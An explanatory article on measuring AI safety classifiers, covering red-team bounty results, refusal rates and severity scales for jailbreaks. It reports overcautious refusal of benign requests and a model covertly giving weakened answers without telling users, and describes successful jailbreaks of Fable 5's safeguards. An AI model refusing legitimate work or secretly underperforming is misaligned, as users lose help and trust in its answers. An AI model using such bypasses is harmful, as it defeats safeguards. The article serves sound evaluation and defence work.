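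A refusal rate on WildChat is not quite an FPR, because Piet and colleagues found some real jailbreaks in the collection. But requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably rare there, so most of the 0.1% should be false positives.

The researchers also compared individual classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The exchanges came from red-teamers whose attempts were not used in training. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it while the model was writing. With the best linear probe, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and better than one built on a model about a third of that size. A weighted average of the probe's score and the Haiku classifier's did better than either alone.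 The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges, but equal weights worked almost as well, so this probably inflated the result only slightly.

An attack success rate of 1.4% doesn't mean a TPR of 98.6%, because some attempts fail without any classifier. In the 2025 study's sample of prompts from the bounty, about 14% got harmful answers from the ordinary model and 0.5% did so with both classifiers in place. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, not the 99.5% you would get by subtracting the success rate from 100%.

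Stored attacks also favor classifiers the attackers never faced, because people adapt their attacks to the system they are attacking. When Sharma and colleagues ran their improved classifiers on prompts from the bounty, fewer attacks succeeded than against the system the participants had targeted. They warned that this result might not be fully representative, since nobody had targeted the improved version.

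### What the live red-teamers found

In the live tests, participants looked for universal jailbreaks that would work on eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Their vulnerability discovery rate was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries.

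The counts are small, so the rates need intervals. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found in a campaign follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number μ leaves 2.5% at each end, as the Clopper–Pearson interval does. For the final system, with one vulnerability, the two ends solve

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

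Dividing by 198,000 queries gives a range from 0.13 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries. The same method gives the other rows.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
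| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.13 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include the rates from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the final system's interval contains the oldest system's measured rate of 18.7.

Two intervals can overlap even when the underlying rates differ, so comparing the systems directly is better. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and final systems together, and 22% of the queries to those two systems went to the final one. If both were equally easy to break, at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be in the final system about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the final system's rate to the oldest's runs from less than 1% to 1.8, so the final system could be more than a hundred times harder to break than the oldest, or somewhat easier.

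There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems, which all read the prompt and response together, are as a group harder to break than the oldest system. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the oldest system, a result at least this favorable would occur about 4.5% of the time. There is almost no evidence that any one of the three is harder to break than another.

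Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, and it did have the lowest measured rate. But they would have needed roughly a million queries against each system to tell 19 per million from 5 per million with reasonable confidence.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the thirteen vulnerabilities may not all be independent discoveries. Anthropic noted in the risk report that many of the universal jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses.

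### Bounties, effort and changed questions

The four campaigns differed in more than their classifiers. Before testing the cascade and the final system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, to practice on. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. They also stopped counting queries against a credit allowance.

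The overall effect of these changes on the discovery rate is unclear. Practice questions and a larger prize should have helped participants find more vulnerabilities. Lower pay for partial success may have discouraged some participants from reporting attacks that worked on six questions, though these would still have counted. Free queries probably led participants to send more queries, which lowers the rate per query even if the classifier is no better. The four new questions could have raised or lowered the rate, as the variation between questions in the 2025 bounty suggests.

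The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. The researchers think the switch to Opus 4 mattered little, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The number of queries is a rough measure of effort. Participants sent the final system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every half-minute, so many must have been quick variations. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. Any rate that uses this count as its denominator therefore depends partly on the classifier being tested.

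One vulnerability in 1,736 hours is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000. The participant who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. The total also includes the time of everyone who found nothing, so the average is a poor guide to what a skilled person can do.

Who takes part can matter more than how many queries they send. In the bounty for the cascade, no single jailbreak elicited answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but this took substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's figure of 5 in 569,000 does not include these jailbreaks.

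### Comparing a stored-attack TPR with a discovery rate

TPR on stored attacks measures something narrow, but does so precisely. Researchers test every classifier on the same attacks at the same false-positive rate, so a difference between two classifiers can't come from the bounty or the participants. With 7,000 exchanges, the 95% interval for a 1.4% success rate is about 1.1% to 1.7%, if the exchanges are independent. Researchers can also repeat the test each time they change a design. Cunningham and colleagues did this to choose the probe's layers and training method, comparing versions that no affordable amount of live red-teaming could have told apart.

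A discovery rate measures how often people find jailbreaks when they can see the classifier's decisions and adapt to them. It covers the whole system, including software errors and the model's own refusals. However, its uncertainty intervals are wide, and it depends on who took part and what they stood to gain.

The discovery rate from red-teaming can't be converted into a TPR, or a TPR into a discovery rate. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries doesn't mean a TPR of 99.9995%, because many of the queries were not complete attacks and the one success required at least six harmful answers from the same method. The discovery rate also doesn't give a particular attacker's chance of success. If every query carried the average risk, someone who sent 10,000 queries would have about a 5% chance of finding a high-risk vulnerability, though the interval around the discovery rate alone makes the range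 0.1% to 24%. An expert's chance could be higher than that, and a beginner's could be close to zero.

A discovery rate, like a TPR, should be reported with a false-positive rate. The comparison between the first three systems in 2026 is fair in this respect because all three had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

### What counts as a success

Discovery rates also depend on how many questions an attack must answer to count as a success. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the 2025 bounty had aimed only at a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Counting attacks that answer six of eight questions partly meets this objection, but an attack that fully answers five is still not counted.

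Two jailbreaks that count equally can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with each of two jailbreaks of the kind that had evaded the oldest system. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who relied on the second would get much worse advice.

In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that is meant to capture such differences. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The total score places the jailbreak on one of five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. By this standard, a system with five minor vulnerabilities could be safer than a system with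 one severe vulnerability. Anthropic used the scale's terms in September 2026, when it reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1.

People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. When testers find only one or two jailbreaks, a single disputed case can double the discovery rate.

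The harm from a vulnerability also depends on how long it stays open. If a new one appeared every 60 days and took 12 days to fix, attackers would have a working method about a fifth of the time. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no public ones from at least the previous six months, while its bounty program had averaged over 100 active participants a month. Bounty participants and outside testers had found others privately. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent of these, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

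## What deployed systems report

The operator of a deployed classifier can count its flags exactly but doesn't know which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. The figure that companies most often publish is therefore the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. With π for the base rate,

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

When attacks are rare, the second term supplies nearly all of the total.

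### What a flag rate reveals

If the classifier for the chatbot with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks a day flags 5,000 exchanges, its flag rate is 0.05%. If it caught every attack, 4,900 of those flags were false and the FPR was 0.049%, and if it caught none, all 5,000 were false and the FPR was 0.05%. The flag rate therefore determines the FPR almost exactly but is consistent with any TPR from 0% to 100%.

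Solving for the TPR shows why:

TPR = (flag rate − (1 − π) × FPR) / π

Dividing by a small base rate π magnifies every error. At 1 attack per 100,000 exchanges, an error of 0.001 percentage points in the FPR changes the calculated TPR by 100 percentage points. Even if the operator knew the long-run FPR exactly, chance would move the daily count of false flags by about 140 in either direction, which is more than the day's attacks. A flag rate limits the TPR only when it is below the base rate. If 0.1% of exchanges were harmful, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of traffic could catch at most half of them.

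Reviewing the flagged exchanges shows how many attacks the classifier caught, but not how many it missed. If reviewers find 60 real attacks among the 5,000 flags, the total number of attacks could still be 61 or 600. Finding the missed attacks by manually reviewing random samples is impractical. If there were 40 in 10 million exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 exchanges to find one.

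Automated labeling can cover that much text, but it has false positives too. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and labeled the replies automatically. They estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. A labeler that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would produce about 10 false positives per 100,000. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. It mainly compares the new model's rate with the old model's under the same procedure, so that shared errors partly cancel.

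An operator that stores traffic can run an improved classifier over old exchanges to find jailbreaks the earlier one missed. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to defend against new jailbreaks and to identify false positives.

### Refusal rates in production

Cunningham and colleagues published the share of production queries that each of their four systems refused, and compared these systems with the one from 2025. The last column multiplies each rate by 10 million exchanges a day.

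| System | Production refusal rate | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The rates for the middle three systems come from the first week after each was deployed. The final system's rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

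All these newer systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. The first three had their thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so this time the calibration set overstated the refusal rate in production. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the separate classifiers' refusal rate was almost twice the exchange classifier's. The two systems guarded different models, so a difference in users could explain some of that gap.

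Most of the fall in refusal rate that the paper emphasizes, from 0.38% to 0.05%, came before the new designs. The researchers' own version of the old design, with separate classifiers, already refused only 0.073%. The final system refused more than the cascade did. Its clearest advantage was that it needed about an eighth of the cascade's computing power.

These refusal rates are upper limits on the overall FPR. If every refusal by the final system was a mistake, its FPR was 0.05%. The rates don't measure how many attacks got through or how unevenly the mistakes were spread across types of request. In offline tests, the linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them refused the same share of WildChat.

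The word "flag" can also refer to different stages of one system. The final system's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, 110 times the roughly 0.05% that the system refused. Either number could appear in a report as the flag rate.

### Exchanges, sessions and tasks

A rate of 0.05% per exchange sounds negligible, but over 100 independent exchanges it gives a 4.9% chance of at least one refusal.

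When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Readers can't compare this with a rate per exchange without knowing how long the sessions were.

| Exchanges in a session | Rate per exchange that affects 5% of sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 100 | 0.051% |

Fable 5's launch figure would match the earlier system's 0.05% if sessions had 100 exchanges, but would allow a rate ten times as high if they had 10. The true rate could be higher in either case because false flags tend to cluster.

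The product's design also affects the number of flags recorded. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request usually goes to a less capable Opus model, and the conversation stays there unless the user switches back. A session that would have had thirty flags therefore often has only one. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a long document can trigger a flag even if the user's message is innocuous.

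*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. This is consistent with the figure of under 5%, which was measured in a different unit and on different traffic, because benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most conversations. The 8% figure is more informative for someone who uses the model for similar tasks.

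### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Unusually, Anthropic set a loose limit on false positives for Fable 5 and explained it publicly, although it did not state the limit as an FPR. Fable 5 shares its underlying system with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because that model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8.

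Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block even though it knew they were probably harmless. The margin was much wider than in any earlier launch. It is meant to absorb small failures, since a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the harmless or low-risk requests inside the margin and has to go much further to reach dangerous ones.

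Fallbacks also make a wide margin less disruptive for users. A wrongly flagged user who gets an answer from Opus loses less than one who gets a refusal, so the best threshold allows more false positives.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. By June 30, when the government lifted the controls, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

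The 99% is a TPR for one technique, measured after Anthropic trained the classifier to block it. It is weak evidence about other attacks, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false flags. It is also unclear whether these blocks prevented any harm. Anthropic considered the behavior routine defensive work, and every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working demonstration in the Amazon report.

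Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update narrowed the margin for biology, reducing fallbacks in that field by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 should now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model.

Anthropic did not give the number of fallbacks before or after the update, so an outsider can't convert the 85% into an FPR. A later billing change gives a rough ranking of its classifiers by FPR. When a classifier for biology, copying or work on frontier AI development stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifiers stop at that stage. The company explains that false-positive rates were lowest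 in the categories it charges for, as of September 2026.

User complaints also provide evidence about false positives, but only if users can see that the system flagged their requests. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose harmless request got a weakened answer could not have known to report it. After a backlash, Anthropic apologized and made these interventions visible.

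### Moving a threshold or improving a classifier

An 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a higher threshold, a better classifier or a narrower definition of what the classifier should block. These changes affect detection very differently.

Suppose classifier A, from the invented pair used earlier, starts with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 64%. Cutting its false flags by 85% lowers its FPR to 0.75%. If the developers do this only by raising the threshold, the TPR falls to 33%. To keep the TPR at 64%, they would have to improve the classifier until the average attack scored about 2.8 instead of 2. Harmless users would see the same drop in false flags either way.

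For the biology update, Anthropic both improved the classifier and changed the boundary between allowed and blocked content. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that set this boundary, to describe benign uses in detail, then made new training data and retrained the classifier. Because this went beyond changing the threshold, detection may not have fallen much. But the company published no detection rate from before or after the update, and said only that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

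The detection results from Fable 5's launch have a similar gap, because Anthropic did not pair any of them with an FPR on harmless cybersecurity requests. An outside partner sent the model harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, and it complied with none of them, whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A system that blocked every cybersecurity request would have had the same result. A bounty program produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

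### Who decides what is benign

To calculate an FPR for cybersecurity requests, the operator has to decide which requests are benign. Anthropic divides the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 receives into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until there are better controls on access |
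| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow |

Both error rates for the same classifier can change depending on whether low-risk and high-risk requests count as positives or negatives. Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 cybersecurity requests and flags 90 of 9,000 benign ones, 320 of 800 low-risk ones, 171 of 180 high-risk ones and 19 of 20 prohibited ones.

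| What counts as harmful | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use only | 95% | 5.8% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 95% | 4.2% |
| Everything except benign use | 51% | 1.0% |

A developer could honestly report any of these rows. The last row has the lowest FPR because blocked low-risk requests no longer count as false positives, but the 480 low-risk requests that were allowed now count as misses.

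For high-risk requests, Anthropic notes that who is doing the work, and with what authorization, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. If a criminal and a hired security tester send the same text, the classifier gives both the same score. Across a group of such pairs, the TPR and the FPR are equal at every threshold, and the only way to do better is to give the system more information.

Companies verify users to find out who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted organizations and individuals, completed 92%. These rates measure the model and its safeguards together, so they don't give an FPR for any one classifier. They do show that the standard safeguards block nearly all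 of this work. Whether that counts as a false-positive problem depends on how many of the people asking are defenders.

The right label for a request can also change over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, requests will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. A fixed test set would then count some requests as misses even though the operator has decided to allow them.

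### Misses of different severity

A TPR counts every missed attack equally. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks instead grades jailbreaks from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do stays at CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. Reviewers may raise the level if the rubric underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

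Suppose each severity level is five times as serious as the one below, so a low-severity miss counts as 1, a medium one as 5, a high one as 25 and a critical one as 125. One classifier misses 10 of 1,000 attacks, all low-severity. Another misses 2, one low and one critical.

| Classifier | TPR | Total severity of misses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 10 |
| Second | 99.8% | 126 |

The second classifier has the higher TPR but lets through more than twelve times as much harm by this measure. An evaluator could report a weighted TPR, which is the total severity of the attacks caught divided by the total severity of all attacks. But evaluators could dispute the weights, and a few critical attacks would determine the result. The scale also rates techniques, so applying it to single prompts, as this example does, takes further judgment.

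Severity also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0.

### Paired figures in OpenAI's system cards

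In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reported that the model's monitors caught 94.8% of the biology items in a test and 80.6% of the cybersecurity items. OpenAI built the test from cases chosen to be difficult, so the monitors might do better on ordinary attacks. It reported these true-positive rates without the corresponding false-positive rates.

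The same card states that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards. Better detection of the same attacks could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of them. Otherwise, the increase must also reflect a broader definition of harmful activity, more false flags or more attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry on a weaker model.

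The cards do report both kinds of error together for the models' own refusals in biology. These refusals come from training, not from a separate classifier, but a reader can compare them in the same way.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 30.4% |
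| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did equally well on the severe requests, but GPT-5.4 wrongly refused almost four times as many benign ones. Astra refused twice as many benign requests as GPT-5.6 Sol and handled more of the severe ones safely. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, Sol would have handled about 97% of the severe requests safely at Astra's rate of wrongful refusals. Astra handled 99.8% safely, so on this test it seems to be better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not merely stricter.

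SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, built the BioTIER benchmark to measure whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer safe ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that good safeguards need to do both. OpenAI reports that on this benchmark, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and 4.7% of the benign ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and 1%.

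Neither result is better on both counts. By the same rough calculation, Sol would have refused about 86% of the marked requests if it had been strict enough to refuse 4.7% of the benign ones. That is slightly more than Astra refused, so the two results seem to differ because of the threshold.

The comparison may not be like for like, because SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for that assessment, while Astra's result is for a configuration with safeguards. BioTIER also counts "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering, so its figures measure the model and filters together. Its benign requests are all about biology, so the 4.7% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.
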